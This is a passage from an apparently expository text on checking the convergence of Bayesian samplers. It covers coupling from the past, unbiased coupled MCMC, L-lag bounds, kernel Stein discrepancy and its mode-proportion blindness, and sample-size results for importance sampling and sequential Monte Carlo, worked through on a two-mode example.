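A user can't run this coupling, because Y has to start from the posterior. One solution is to start a copy from every state, and another is to replace Y with a delayed copy of X.

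### Coupling from the past

Propp and Wilson (1996) used the first approach in *Exact sampling with coupled Markov chains and applications to statistical mechanics*. Consider a chain with states 1, 2 and 3 that moves according to a fair coin flip at each step. It moves up one state on heads and down one on tails, but stays put if the move would take it below 1 or above 3. In the long run, it spends a third of its time in each state.

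Running copies forward from all three states until they meet gives the wrong distribution. They meet only after two heads or two tails in a row, which puts them at 3 or 1, so this procedure never returns 2. *Coupling from the past* fixes the end of the run at time 0 and moves the start back instead:

1. Toss a coin for the step from time −1 to time 0, and run a copy from each state.
2. If the copies disagree at time 0, start at time −2. Toss a coin for the new, earlier step, but keep the coin already tossed for the last one.
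3. Keep doubling the length of the run, to 4 steps, then 8 and so on, until all copies agree at time 0. Return their common state.

Suppose the last coin is tails. Of the copies started at time −1, the one at 1 stays there and the one at 3 moves to 2, so they disagree. The coin before it is heads, so copies started at time −2 also end at 1 and 2. The two coins before that are both heads, so copies started at time −4 all reach 3 by time −2. They stay there on the next head and move to 2 on the final tail, so the method returns 2.

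This draw is exact because the returned state always matches the time-0 state of an imaginary chain that has been running forever on the same coins. That chain has exactly the long-run distribution at time 0, and these coins take it to state 2 whatever state it was in at time −4. The probabilities of the coin sequences that lead to 2 add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. If the user tossed fresh coins at each restart, sequences that bring the copies together quickly would count too often, and state 2 would come up only about 15 per cent of the time.

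In this example, running the copies from 1 and 3 is enough, because the moves keep the copies in order and the remaining copy always lies between them. An update that preserves order in this way is called *monotone*. Monotone updates make the method practical for some enormous state spaces, such as that of the *Ising model*, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. A 32 × 32 grid has 2^1024 states, but running two copies is enough, one starting with all spins up and the other with all spins down, because every other copy stays between them.

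Few posteriors have this structure. Many have unbounded parameters, with no highest or lowest state to start from. Even with yes-or-no quantities, data can destroy the ordering. For example, if two faults could each explain the same alarm, learning that one is present makes the other less likely. Wilson's primer (1999) describes coupling from the past and a related method, Fill's algorithm, as the two predominant ways to get perfect samples from coupled chains. *Perfect Sampling* (2024), a handbook review, cautions that the benefits of such methods come with drawbacks.

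The two-mode example qualifies if we divide the line into the 26 cells used earlier. But the copies from the two ends can't meet until one of them crosses the valley, so the run would typically have to start at least 10^19 steps back. At a billion steps a second, that would take more than three centuries, so the user would get no answer rather than a wrong one.

### An estimate with no starting bias

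Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé (2017) took the second route in *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings*. Their method needs only two copies of the chain, X and Y, and no ordering. Both start from the same distribution, chosen by the user, and Y runs one step behind X.

The posterior average of a quantity h is the limit of the average of h(X_t) as t grows. That limit equals the average at some step k plus all the later changes from one step to the next. Since Y_(t−1) has the same distribution as X_(t−1), it can take its place in each change. If the copies meet at time τ, so that X_t = Y_(t−1) from then on, all later terms are zero. This gives an estimate that takes finite time:

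H_k = h(X_k) + the sum of [h(X_t) − h(Y_(t−1))] for t from k + 1 to τ − 1.

The estimator's expected value is exactly the posterior average of h if long meeting times are exponentially rare and h doesn't vary too much along the chain.

In the alarm case, let h be 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise, and start both copies at "no fault" with k = 0. X moves first and goes to "fault". The copies are then in opposite states until they meet, so the terms of the sum alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. The estimate is 1 if the number of terms is odd and 0 if it is even. The probability of an odd number is 0.4375 × (1 + 0.5625² + 0.5625⁴ + …), which is exactly 0.64.

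With continuous quantities, two independent copies would never land on the same point, so the coupling has to make them meet. In Metropolis-Hastings, let p and q be the densities from which X and Y draw their proposals. The algorithm draws a proposal z for X and uses it for Y too with probability min{1, q(z)/p(z)}. Otherwise it draws Y's proposal from the part of q that lies above p. This *maximal coupling* makes identical proposals as likely as possible. Both copies then use the same random number to accept or reject.

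A single H_k can vary greatly between runs, so Jacob and colleagues average H_k through H_m from the same run. The result is an ordinary chain average plus a correction, and it takes about as much work as 2(τ − 1) + max(1, m + 1 − τ) steps of one chain. They tested it on an equal mixture of N(−4,1) and N(4,1), with proposals wide enough to cross between the modes. The work multiplied by the variance was 1,878 times that of a long ordinary run with k = m = 1, and 1.2 times with k = 200 and m = 4,000.

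Coupling lets many processors each run short chains, so that the average has no starting bias. On a 32 × 32 Ising model near the temperature at which large regions align, coupled copies that updated one spin at a time took more than a million steps to meet. Copies that used parallel tempering with 16 chains met soon enough for 500 processors to produce 1,858 estimates in half an hour. When the task was to choose which of 1,000 or 5,000 variables predict an outcome, average meeting times ranged from about 4,700 to 217,000 steps, depending on the data.

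### The L-lag bound

Meeting times also give a bound on the error. Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, run Y a chosen number of steps L behind X. The distance from the chain's distribution at step t to the posterior is at most the distance from step t to step t + L, plus the distance from t + L to t + 2L, and so on. Each of these is at most the probability that X at the later step differs from Y at the earlier one. Counting the differences in each run gives

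total variation distance at step t ≤ the expected value of max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With L = 100, a run whose copies meet at τ = 350 contributes 3 at step 0, 1 at step 150 and nothing from step 250 onwards. The user averages these contributions over many independent runs.

In the alarm case, the true distance after ten steps is 0.0020. The bound is 0.0072 with a lag of 1 and exactly 0.0020 with a lag of 2. Longer lags generally tighten the bound because they divide the path to the posterior into fewer pieces, but with a lag of L, each run needs L steps before the copies can meet.

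Biswas and colleagues tested the bound on a chain that starts at 10 and samples from N(0,1). With a lag of 150 and 10,000 runs, the bound was close to the exact distance. They also used it to compare samplers for a logistic regression with 49 coefficients, fitted to 1,000 people's credit records. A Gibbs sampler, which redraws groups of unknowns in turn, had lower bounds than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at each of four settings. The samplers' true order could differ because the bounds aren't tight. *Mixing times of data-augmentation Gibbs samplers for high-dimensional probit regression* (2025) uses the same estimates to check how tight its proved bounds are.

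### When long meeting times are missing

The inequality holds for the exact expected value, but users have only an average over the runs they made. Meeting times have no upper limit, so rare, very long meeting times can account for most of the expected value yet never appear in the sample.

Jacob and colleagues showed this on their equal mixture by estimating the probability that the quantity exceeds 3, which is about 0.421. Each row of the table comes from 1,000 runs.

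| Proposal variance | Starting distribution | Average meeting time | 99th percentile | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | mean 10, standard deviation 10 | 20 | 105 | – |
| 1 | mean 10, standard deviation 10 | 769 | 9,186 | 0.397 to 0.430 |
| 1 | mean 10, standard deviation 1 | 9 | 35 | 0.799 to 0.816 |

In the last row, nearly every copy starts on the side of the mode at 4 and meets its partner there. The meeting times look excellent, but the interval is far from the true value. When Jacob and colleagues added 9,000 runs, one copy crossed to the other mode before meeting its partner in a few of them. The interval widened to between −0.353 and 1.595. This is useless as an estimate of a probability, but it does show that something is wrong.

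Biswas and colleagues found the same problem with their bound. At a lag of 1, all 1,000 runs met quickly in the nearer mode, while samples of 5,000 and 10,000 runs included much longer meeting times and gave very different bounds. At a lag of 18,000, the bounds from all three sample sizes agreed.

In the two-mode example, neither more runs nor a longer lag would help. Copies that start near zero usually meet within about ten steps, and the estimated bound is zero from the longest observed meeting time onwards, although the true distance is 0.01. The estimate's exact expected value is at least 0.01 because of runs in which one copy crosses the valley before meeting the other. Those runs have a probability below 10^-20, and their copies would take more than 10^20 steps to meet. The estimate of the probability of harm is also unbiased, but it would be zero in every feasible run.

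### What coupled runs can certify

Coupled runs can certify a narrower claim about how much the chain's distribution changes between steps t and t + L. The distance between the distributions at those steps is at most the probability that the copies haven't met by step t + L. Unlike the expected meeting time, a probability can't exceed 1, so a finite sample can bound it. If all 1,000 pairs in a sample meet by step 50 + L, the probability of not meeting by then is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In the two-mode example this claim is correct, because the chain's distribution barely changes over any run of practical length, even though that distribution isn't the posterior.

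Even a theorem with a very loose bound can supply the missing part. For the ten-dimensional autoregressive chain, Rosenthal's bound proves that about 3.3 million steps bring the distance below 0.01. Suppose a user sets L to 3.3 million and all 1,000 pairs meet within 20 steps of the lag. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, the distribution at step 20 is within 0.003 of the distribution 3.3 million steps later, which is within 0.01 of the target. The error at step 20 is therefore at most 0.013, with the same confidence. The test takes about 3.3 billion steps, but later runs can stop after 20.

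Jacob and colleagues also prove a bound on the meeting time. If the chain satisfies a drift condition, and two copies in the central region always have at least a fixed chance of meeting at the next step, then the probability of a meeting time above n shrinks geometrically as n grows. With explicit constants, this would limit the contribution of unobserved runs. The theorem shows only that the constants exist, so the user would have to work them out for each model.

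Without such a proof, the best protection is to spread out the starting points. Atchadé and Jacob (2024), in *Unbiased Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, recommend this or a longer lag for targets with several modes. In the two-mode example, drawing the starting points from the Cauchy distribution used earlier would put about 60 of 1,000 pairs on opposite sides of the valley, and the user would notice that these pairs didn't meet. In high dimensions, though, few or no starting points may lead to a narrow mode.

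The user also cannot discard unfinished pairs, because keeping only the runs that finish first introduces a bias, as Atchadé and Jacob warn. Here, dropping the 60 pairs would lower the estimated probability of harm from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Waiting for every run can take a long time on parallel hardware, since the slowest run determines the finishing time. *GPU-Parallelization of Markov Chain Pool Decoding with Unbiased MCMC* (2026) deals with these random completion times on graphics processors.

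### Couplings for high-dimensional and Hamiltonian samplers

A poor coupling usually makes the bound too high, which is safer than too low, because the chain may converge before the copies meet. Jacob and colleagues found that with a basic maximal coupling, the average meeting time on bell-curve targets grew exponentially with the dimension, even when both copies started from the target. With a *reflection* coupling, the growth was close to linear. When the proposals don't coincide, this coupling gives Y the same random move as X, but reversed along the line between the two copies.

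*Couplings of the Random-Walk Metropolis algorithm* (2021) reports that even in ten dimensions, meeting times differ more than tenfold between the best and worst couplings. In *Scalable couplings for the random walk Metropolis algorithm*, Papp and Sherlock (2022) identified a weakness in the reflection coupling and designed a new coupling that provably brings copies of the chain together as fast as possible in standard high-dimensional limits.

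Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is harder to couple. Giving both copies the same momentum can bring them closer, but to meet, they need different momenta whose paths end at exactly the same point. Atchadé and Jacob describe solving this by mixing in random-walk steps that allow exact meetings. The choice between the two kinds of step can't depend on how close the copies are, because neither copy would then follow the original chain's rules.

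Some recent couplings are tools for proofs. *Tail-Sensitive KL and Rényi Convergence of Unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a one-step coupling to bound the KL divergence for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo without the accept/reject test. Oberdörster couples a sampler that reuses one random number for a series of accept/reject decisions. Reusing the number lets energy errors in successive steps partly cancel, so the sampler rejects fewer moves and keeps its direction for longer.

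Other couplings are meant for users to run. *Multi-Marginal Couplings for Metropolis–Hastings* (Phan, Khisti and colleagues, 2026) couples many chains at once. All the chains select their proposals from a shared random pool instead of being assigned partners in advance, so chains close to each other tend to merge first. This cut meeting times by up to half compared with existing methods.

In *General coupling-based f-divergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Corenflos and Dau (2025) give each chain an importance weight based on its starting point. When two chains meet, they average their weights, and the remaining spread in the weights gives an upper bound on the KL divergence and several other measures of error. The method needs no lag, but its bounds are looser than the L-lag bound and hold only as the number of chains goes to infinity. If the chains in the two-mode example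 start from N(0,1), practically every starting point has the same weight, so the estimated error is zero before the chains have moved.

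## Can the quality of a finished sample be computed?

The checks described so far need several chains, or pairs of chains that share random numbers. A user who has only a list of draws can calculate the kernel Stein discrepancy, which compares the draws with the target density. For many targets, the discrepancy goes to zero only if the sample converges to the target. But the calculation uses the target only at the points in the sample, so it can miss a distant mode. Users can also rarely convert the result into a useful bound on a probability.

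### The score and Stein's identity

The *score* of a density p is the gradient of its logarithm. In one dimension, it is the slope s(x) of log p(x), which is −x for N(0,1). Users can compute prior times likelihood, which equals Z times p. The logarithm of this product is log p plus the constant log Z, and a constant has zero slope, so users can compute the score without knowing Z.

Now take a smooth function g for which p(x)g(x) goes to zero at both ends of the line. The total change in pg from one end to the other is zero, so its derivative integrates to zero. That derivative is pg′ + p′g, and p′ equals ps. This gives *Stein's identity*:

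the average of g′(x) + s(x)g(x) under p is 0.

Every choice of g gives a test of a sample. For N(0,1) and g(x) = x, the quantity to average is 1 − x², so the test checks whether the average square is 1. A sample with an average square of 1.5 fails. But a sample with half its points at −1 and half at 1 passes even though it isn't normally distributed, so a user needs many different functions g.

### The kernel Stein discrepancy

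*Measuring Sample Quality with Stein's Method* (2015) turned this identity, until then mainly a tool for proofs, into a computable measure of sample quality. The *kernel Stein discrepancy* (KSD) is the largest average of g′ + sg over the sample, in absolute value, that any g in a large family can produce. The family consists of functions built from a *kernel* k(x, y), which measures how similar two points are, with a limit of 1 on each function's overall size, or norm. The maximum then has an exact formula:

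KSD² = (1/n²) × the sum of k_p(x_i, x_j) over all pairs of sample points,

where k_p(x, y) = s(x)s(y)k + s(x) ∂k/∂y + s(y) ∂k/∂x + ∂²k/∂x∂y.

A common choice is the inverse multiquadric kernel, k = 1/√(1 + (x − y)²). Suppose the target is N(0,1) and the sample is −1 and 1. Each point paired with itself gives 2, and each of the two mixed pairs gives −0.93. KSD² is the average of these four values, 0.53, so the KSD is 0.73. If both points were at 1, the KSD would be 1.41.

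The amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size. In the experiments in *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels* (Gorham and Mackey, 2017), the computation took at most 0.16 seconds for 1,000 points on four cores, and up to 400 seconds for 50,000 points in 51 dimensions on 16 cores.

Unlike R-hat and effective sample size, the KSD can detect a sampler that converges to the wrong distribution. Gorham and Mackey tuned a fast but biased sampler in which one setting trades accuracy for speed. Effective sample size was highest at the fastest setting they tried, where the draws were much too spread out. The KSD was lowest at an intermediate setting, where the draws matched the target best.

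### When a KSD near zero implies convergence

Gorham and Mackey proved that with the inverse multiquadric kernel, the KSD goes to zero only if the sample's averages of bounded continuous functions converge to the target's. The result requires that the target's score not change too abruptly, and that following the score bring any two points that are far enough apart closer together at some minimum rate. Mixtures of normal distributions with equal covariance and logistic regression posteriors with normal priors meet both conditions.

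With Gaussian and Matérn kernels, which are also common, the KSD can go to zero in three or more dimensions for a sample that doesn't converge to anything, because these kernels shrink quickly with distance. Gorham and Mackey spread n points over a d-dimensional ball of radius 2n^(1/d) log n, far enough apart that pairs of different points contribute almost nothing. For a standard normal target, each point's pairing with itself still contributes roughly its squared distance from the origin. Divided by n², these contributions total at most about 4n^(2/d − 1)(log n)², which goes to zero when d is 3 or more. The inverse multiquadric kernel shrinks slowly enough that distant pairs still contribute. In a test with 500 slightly shifted normal draws in 25 dimensions, it detected the shift every time, compared with 2 per cent of the time for the Gaussian kernel.

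*Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (Kanagawa, Barp and colleagues, 2022) shows that even with the better kernel, the KSD can fail to detect an error in a variance. Suppose a sample from a five-dimensional standard normal includes one stray point with weight 1/10,000, located at 100 in every coordinate. The average square of each coordinate is then about 2 instead of 1. If the sample grows while the stray point moves outwards to keep this error constant, the usual KSD still goes to zero. Kanagawa and colleagues designed kernels that grow with distance from the origin, and proved that with these kernels the KSD goes to zero only if the variances also converge.

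### Does a KSD of 0.05 limit the error in a probability?

With the inverse multiquadric kernel, n independent draws from a standard normal target have an average squared kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD²) of 2/n, so a KSD of 0.05 is typical of a perfect sample of 800 draws. *Measuring Sample Quality in Algorithms for Intractable Normalizing Function Problems* (2021) compares the KSD with a threshold from a bootstrap, which uses random reweighting to estimate how large the KSD would be for a correct sample. This comparison gives a pass or fail but doesn't bound the error.

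To get a limit for a particular event, the user has to find a function g for which g′ + sg equals 1 minus the event's true probability inside the event, and 0 minus that probability outside it. The error in the estimated probability is then the sample average of g′ + sg, which is at most the KSD times the norm of g. (The event's sharp edge has to be smoothed slightly for g to belong to the family.)

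In the two-mode example, define harm as a value above 10. Solving for g then gives about −0.0099/p(x) between the modes, where p falls to 1.5 × 10^-23. The norm of g is therefore at least 6 × 10^20, so a KSD of 0.05 shows only that the error in the probability of harm is below some number larger than 10^19. For a standard normal target and the event "above zero", the absolute value of g never exceeds 0.63, so a useful bound on the error is more plausible.

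Kanagawa and colleagues prove that, for functions with a slope of at most 1 and limited curvature, the error in any average is at most a constant times a power of the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD). With a kernel based on the Matérn family, that power is at best 0.24 in one dimension and 0.07 in ten. Raised to that power, a KSD of 0.05 becomes 0.49 in one dimension and 0.82 in ten, before multiplication by the constant. To halve the ten-dimensional figure, the user would need a KSD about 26,000 times smaller, which takes about 700 million times as many draws.

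The constant can also be enormous. It depends on how quickly the influence of the starting point fades in a Langevin process. A standard estimate of that includes the factor e^(LR²/8), where L is the score's maximum rate of increase and R is the distance between two points beyond which the score always pulls them closer together. In the two-mode example, L is 99 and R is about 20, so the factor is about 10^2150.

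### The two-mode example

At any point, the score of a mixture is an average of its components' scores, weighted by the probability that the point came from each component (*Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, 2026). At zero, the weight on the small mode is about 10^-89, so the mixture's score differs from that of N(0,1) by about 3 × 10^-88. At 5, the difference is still below 10^-44.

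Suppose a user has 10,000 draws from N(0,1), with none near 20. In 16-digit arithmetic, their KSD is the same whether the target is the mixture or N(0,1), typically about 0.014. A perfect sample from the mixture, with about 100 draws near 20, typically has the same KSD. So does a sample with half or all of its draws near 20. This insensitivity to the share of draws in each mode is called *mode-proportion blindness*.

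With unlimited draws from N(0,1), the KSD would level off above zero, at no more than 2.4 × 10^-23, which is consistent with the convergence theorem. But random variation would hide a value that small until the sample had about 10^45 draws.

When modes are close together, the KSD can detect that one is missing. Gorham and Mackey drew samples from only one mode of a target with equal modes at −1.5 and 1.5, and the KSD stayed clearly above zero. About 7 per cent of those draws fall past the midpoint, where the score of the mixture differs greatly from that of the single mode.

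Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023) increased the separation in *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*. They took 1,000 draws from one of two equal modes and applied a KSD test designed to reject 5 per cent of correct samples. When the modes were 6 or more units apart, the test also rejected only about 5 per cent of these one-mode samples. They prove that the test loses its power if the sample size grows more slowly than e^(Δ²/64), where Δ is the separation. At a separation of 20, that expression is only about 500, so this result greatly understates the problem in the two-mode example.

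### Thinning can make a good sample worse

*Stein thinning* shortens the output of a Markov chain by selecting points one at a time to keep the KSD as low as possible. Bénard, Staber and Da Veiga (2023), in *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning*, tested it on a two-dimensional mixture with two modes six standard deviations apart and 20 per cent of the probability in the left one. They drew 3,000 points directly from the target and thinned them to 300. Over 100 repetitions, an average of 53 per cent of the selected points were in the left mode.

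Their theorem explains why the share is close to half. Let A be the KSD² of the left mode's points alone, and B that of the right mode's points. When the modes are far apart, pairs with one point in each mode add almost nothing to the total KSD². If the left mode gets a share w of the weight, the total is about w²A + (1 − w)²B, which is smallest at w = B/(A + B). When the two modes have similar shapes, A and B are similar, so w is close to 1/2 whatever the true weights are. In the two-mode example, thinning a perfect sample could therefore raise the estimated probability of harm from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent.

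Bénard and colleagues also show that thinning can select points where the density is at a minimum, because the score is zero there, just as it is at a peak. If we increase the kernel's length scale to 10 in the two-mode example, 50 copies of the lowest point in the valley have a KSD of 0.10, while 50 perfect draws typically have a KSD of about 0.14.

### Repairs that need more than the score

Bénard and colleagues' repair, regularised thinning, adds a penalty for low density and another for points where the log density curves upwards. Neither penalty requires Z. In the same experiment, the left mode's share fell to 11 per cent, which is closer to the correct 20 per cent but now too low. The strength of the first penalty matters, but users can't tune it for their own problem because they have no independent measure of the result's quality. This penalty also depends on a mode's height but not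 its width, and both affect the mode's probability. In ten dimensions, a bell curve twice as wide as another of the same height holds 1,024 times as much probability. Thinning can only select from existing draws, so it cannot restore a missing mode.

Liu and colleagues instead move the sample points before computing the KSD, using a Markov chain that proposes jumps between modes and leaves the target distribution unchanged. A correct sample stays correct, but one that gives the modes the wrong weights can become distorted within each mode, which the KSD can detect. In their test with one mode missing, this raised the detection rate from about 5 per cent to almost 100 per cent. The method must first locate the modes by optimisation, and in the two-mode example a search started from draws near zero would find only the mode at zero.

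Afzali, Muthukumarana and Wang (2025) study the related task of fitting a model by minimising its KSD from the data. In *Correcting Mode Proportion Bias in Generalized Bayesian Inference*, they multiply g′ + sg by a weight that depends on the density. They tested this on 82 galaxy velocities, after replacing 10 or 20 per cent of them with a separate cluster. The weighted method recovered both peaks, while the unweighted method found only one.

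The theory behind this method wrongly assumes that the weighted quantity still averages zero under the target. For N(0,1), g(x) = x and a weight of 1/|log p(x)|, which is essentially the recommended choice, the average is about 0.30. Even unlimited draws from the target therefore wouldn't bring the discrepancy to zero. The weight also depends on Z, which the user doesn't know. Multiplying g by the weight before applying Stein's identity would restore the zero average, but the result would be an ordinary KSD with a different kernel, and it would still miss the second mode.

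For models whose gradients take a lot of computation, Fisher and Oates (2022), in *Gradient-Free Kernel Stein Discrepancy*, instead use the score of a simpler density and the ratio between that density and the model's. They list well-separated regions of high probability among the method's four main failure modes.

Taking more derivatives doesn't solve the problem either. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that models trained to match a target's score can get the mode weights wrong, and that matching higher derivatives of the log density has the same weakness. In the two-mode example, the second derivative near zero is −1 to dozens of decimal places, with or without the small mode.

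Adding noise is more promising, because it blurs the modes until they overlap. With noise of standard deviation 10, the score at 20 is −0.185 for the two-mode example and −0.198 for N(0,1), a difference that is easy to detect numerically. Diffusion models use the same approach, learning scores at many noise levels, and the 2026 paper on mixture weights reports that they recover the weights accurately. A single noise level isn't always enough. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves that, for mixtures of two regression lines, the training signal for the weights at any fixed noise level vanishes as the lines move apart.

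A diffusion model learns these blurred scores from data that already include both modes. A user checking a posterior sample has only the unblurred density, and must average over the posterior to compute the blurred score at a point. If the user estimates that average from the draws near zero, the estimate will also leave out the mode at 20.

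## How many samples do importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo need?

Importance sampling draws each sample independently, so it has no chain that can get stuck. Its accuracy depends on how well the proposal covers the posterior. Theorems give the number of samples it needs, but that number depends on the unknown posterior and can grow exponentially with the dimension. Sequential Monte Carlo avoids much of this growth by approaching the posterior in stages, but its finite-sample guarantees depend on mixing times that users rarely know.

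### Where the weights come from

Let p be the posterior density, q the proposal density, and w = p/q the importance weight. The average of a quantity h under p is the integral of h × p. Since p = w × q, this equals the integral of h × w × q, which is the average of h × w under q.

Since p contains the unknown Z, users compute r = Z × w, which is the prior times the likelihood, divided by q. The average of r over the draws estimates Z. Dividing the sum of h × r by the sum of r gives the *self-normalised* estimate of the average of h.

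In the alarm case, suppose the proposal draws "fault" and "no fault" with probability 0.5 each. Then r is 0.08/0.5 = 0.16 for a fault and 0.045/0.5 = 0.09 for no fault. If 1,000 draws split evenly, the average of r is 0.125, which is Z, and the estimated probability of a fault is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64.

### The exponential of the KL divergence

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that importance sampling needs roughly e^D draws, where D is the KL divergence from the target to the proposal, which is the average of log w under the target, and w is the importance weight. The result is informative when log w varies little compared with D across typical points of the target.

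Suppose the proposal is a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions and the target is the same distribution shifted by 0.5 in every coordinate. Then D is 100 × 0.5²/2 = 12.5, and e^12.5 is about 270,000. With a shift of 1, D is 50 and e^50 is about 5 × 10^21. Drawing that many samples would take more than 160,000 years at a billion draws a second.

These numbers are thresholds on a logarithmic scale, and 270,000 draws would usually be too few. With a shift of 0.5 in each of 100 coordinates, the centres of the proposal and the target are 5 units apart. Along the line between them, the furthest of 270,000 draws typically gets about 4.5 units from the proposal's centre, and 70 per cent of the target's probability lies beyond that. Reaching 7 units, which would cover 98 per cent of the target's probability, takes about 8 × 10^11 draws.

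Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, explain the difference. They prove that, over a series of steadily harder problems, the estimate converges to the truth if and only if w at a typical target point becomes negligible compared with the number of draws. In the Gaussian example, the logarithm of w has a standard deviation of 5 under the target, so many target points have weights far above e^12.5. For the estimate to converge as the dimension grows, the logarithm of the number of draws must exceed D by a growing number of these standard deviations.

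Chatterjee and Diaconis also give an error bound for a finite number of draws. To guarantee an expected error of at most 0.1 for a quantity between −1 and 1, the bound requires more than 10^17 draws in the Gaussian example, while a simple variance calculation requires 7 × 10^12. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that their bounds may not be tight. They add that users can't be expected to calculate D, because people turn to importance sampling when they don't understand the target well.

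Self-normalising doesn't reduce the number of draws needed, and it can hide the fact that there are too few. With a shift of 1 per coordinate, the proposal's centre is 10 units from the target's. Under the target, the probability that a point lies less than 6 units along the line from the proposal's centre to the target's is about 0.00003. But in 99.9 per cent of runs with a million draws from the proposal, every draw meets this condition, so the self-normalised estimate of that probability is exactly 1.

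### Effective sample size and k-hat

Users usually judge a run by its weights. The weight-based *effective sample size* is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Five draws with weights 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of 64/20, or 3.2.

With many draws, the effective share of the sample approaches 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the variance of w under the proposal. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses the same quantity to give sufficient and necessary sample sizes. In the Gaussian example with a shift of 0.5, 1 + χ² is e^25, so each effective draw takes about 70 billion actual ones. But you can't detect this from a run of 270,000 draws, because the formula for effective sample size never gives a value below 1.

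The estimated standard error has a similar weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis used 100 tosses of a fair coin as the proposal and 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time as the target. They estimated the total probability, which is 1. After a million draws, the true standard error is about 1.7, but the estimated one stayed fairly small throughout their run. They also prove that, for any tolerance, the usual variance check will probably pass by some fixed number of draws, however poor the proposal. That number is so large in their proof that the theorem is mainly of theoretical interest.

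A more sensitive diagnostic looks at the largest weights. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the upper tail of the weights. From 10,000 draws, they use the 300 largest. The fitted shape parameter, *k-hat*, measures how heavy the tail is:

- Below 0.5, the fit suggests that the weights have a finite variance, so the usual standard errors apply.
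- Between 0.5 and about 0.7, the variance is infinite, but estimates are still useful if the user replaces the largest weights with smoothed values from the fitted curve.
- Above 0.7, the software should warn the user that the estimates are unreliable.

These thresholds come from theory and simulation. They work well when some of the draws fall where the proposal covers the target poorly, because those draws have unusually large weights.

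### The two-mode example

If the proposal is N(0,1), the weight at x is 0.99 + 0.01 × e^(20x − 200). Among 10,000 draws, the largest x is about 4, where the second term is smaller than 10^-50. All the weights are therefore equal in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the effective sample size is 10,000 and there is no tail to fit for k-hat. A slightly wider proposal with a standard deviation of 1.2 gives an effective sample size of about 9,500. The weights then have a maximum within the region the draws reach, which corresponds to a k-hat below zero. Both diagnostics indicate near-perfect sampling, and the estimated probability of harm is zero.

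The KL divergence from the target to N(0,1) is also misleading. It is 1.94, which gives e^D ≈ 7 draws, but the condition for using e^D fails because log w is nearly constant across 99 per cent of the target and about 195 in the rest. For the small mode alone, the divergence is 200 and the threshold is about 7 × 10^86 draws.

Now suppose the proposal is uniform between −10 and 30. The estimated probability of harm is 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. This sample is better than the previous one, even though the effective sample size falls to about 900. Wide proposals like this work well in one dimension, but in ten dimensions, with two bell curves in a box 40 units wide in every direction, each effective draw would take about 30 billion actual draws.

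Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a different diagnostic, the expected ratio of the largest weight to the total weight, but they show that it can also fail when the draws miss an important region. In their counterexample, the proposal is uniform over N points, one of which holds slightly more than half of the target's probability, while the others share the rest equally. If N is a million, 1,000 draws miss the heavy point 99.9 per cent of the time, and the largest weight is then a thousandth of the total.

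### Reweight, resample, move

Weights collapse in high dimensions because small mismatches multiply across coordinates. In the Gaussian example with a shift of 0.5, each coordinate multiplies the effective fraction of the sample by 0.78. That fraction is about 0.08 after 10 coordinates and about 10^-11 after 100.

Sequential Monte Carlo replaces one large change of distribution with a series of small ones. Marion, Mathews and Schmidler (2018), in *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators*, analyse a version that starts with N independent draws, called particles, from an easy distribution such as the prior. Each stage has three steps:

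1. *Reweight.* Give each particle a weight equal to the next stage's unnormalised density divided by the current one.
2. *Resample.* Draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
3. *Move.* Apply t steps of a Markov chain whose long-run distribution is the new stage's target.

In the Gaussian example, ten equal tempering stages would each shift the centre by half a unit. The effective share would then be 78 per cent at each stage, and the moves would spread out the copies before the next reweighting.

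The theorem by Marion and colleagues gives explicit numbers. Let S be the number of stages, and suppose that no stage's density is ever more than B times the previous one's. Then the final average of any quantity between −1 and 1 is within ε of the truth with probability at least 3/4, provided that

- N is at least ½ log(128S) × max{9B², 1/ε²};
- t is long enough for every stage's chain to get within total variation distance 1/(8NS) of its target, from any start whose density is at most twice the target's.

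Taking the median of several runs raises the probability. With 10 stages, B = 2 and ε = 0.05, the theorem requires 1,431 particles. At each stage, 124 steps per particle are enough if every chain has a spectral gap of at least 0.1, for a total of about 1.8 million steps.

This much computation is practical, but the user must prove the values of B and the mixing times. The theorem doesn't cover the shifted Gaussians, because the ratio of their densities is unbounded. Marion and colleagues apply it to log-concave targets, including Bayesian logistic regression, and get bounds within a logarithmic factor of those for ordinary Markov chains. In the two-mode example, the final chain's spectral gap is at most about 2 × 10^-21, so the spectral-gap version of the theorem would require more than 10^21 steps per particle.

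### Targets with several modes

Resampling can give the modes the right weights even if no particle crosses between them. *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators on Multimodal Target Distributions* (Mathews and Schmidler, 2022) proves a bound that only requires each chain to mix within its own mode. For some targets, this makes sequential Monte Carlo provably fast where a single Markov chain would take exponentially long. The number of particles in the bound grows with 1/μ², where μ is the smallest probability that any mode has at any stage.

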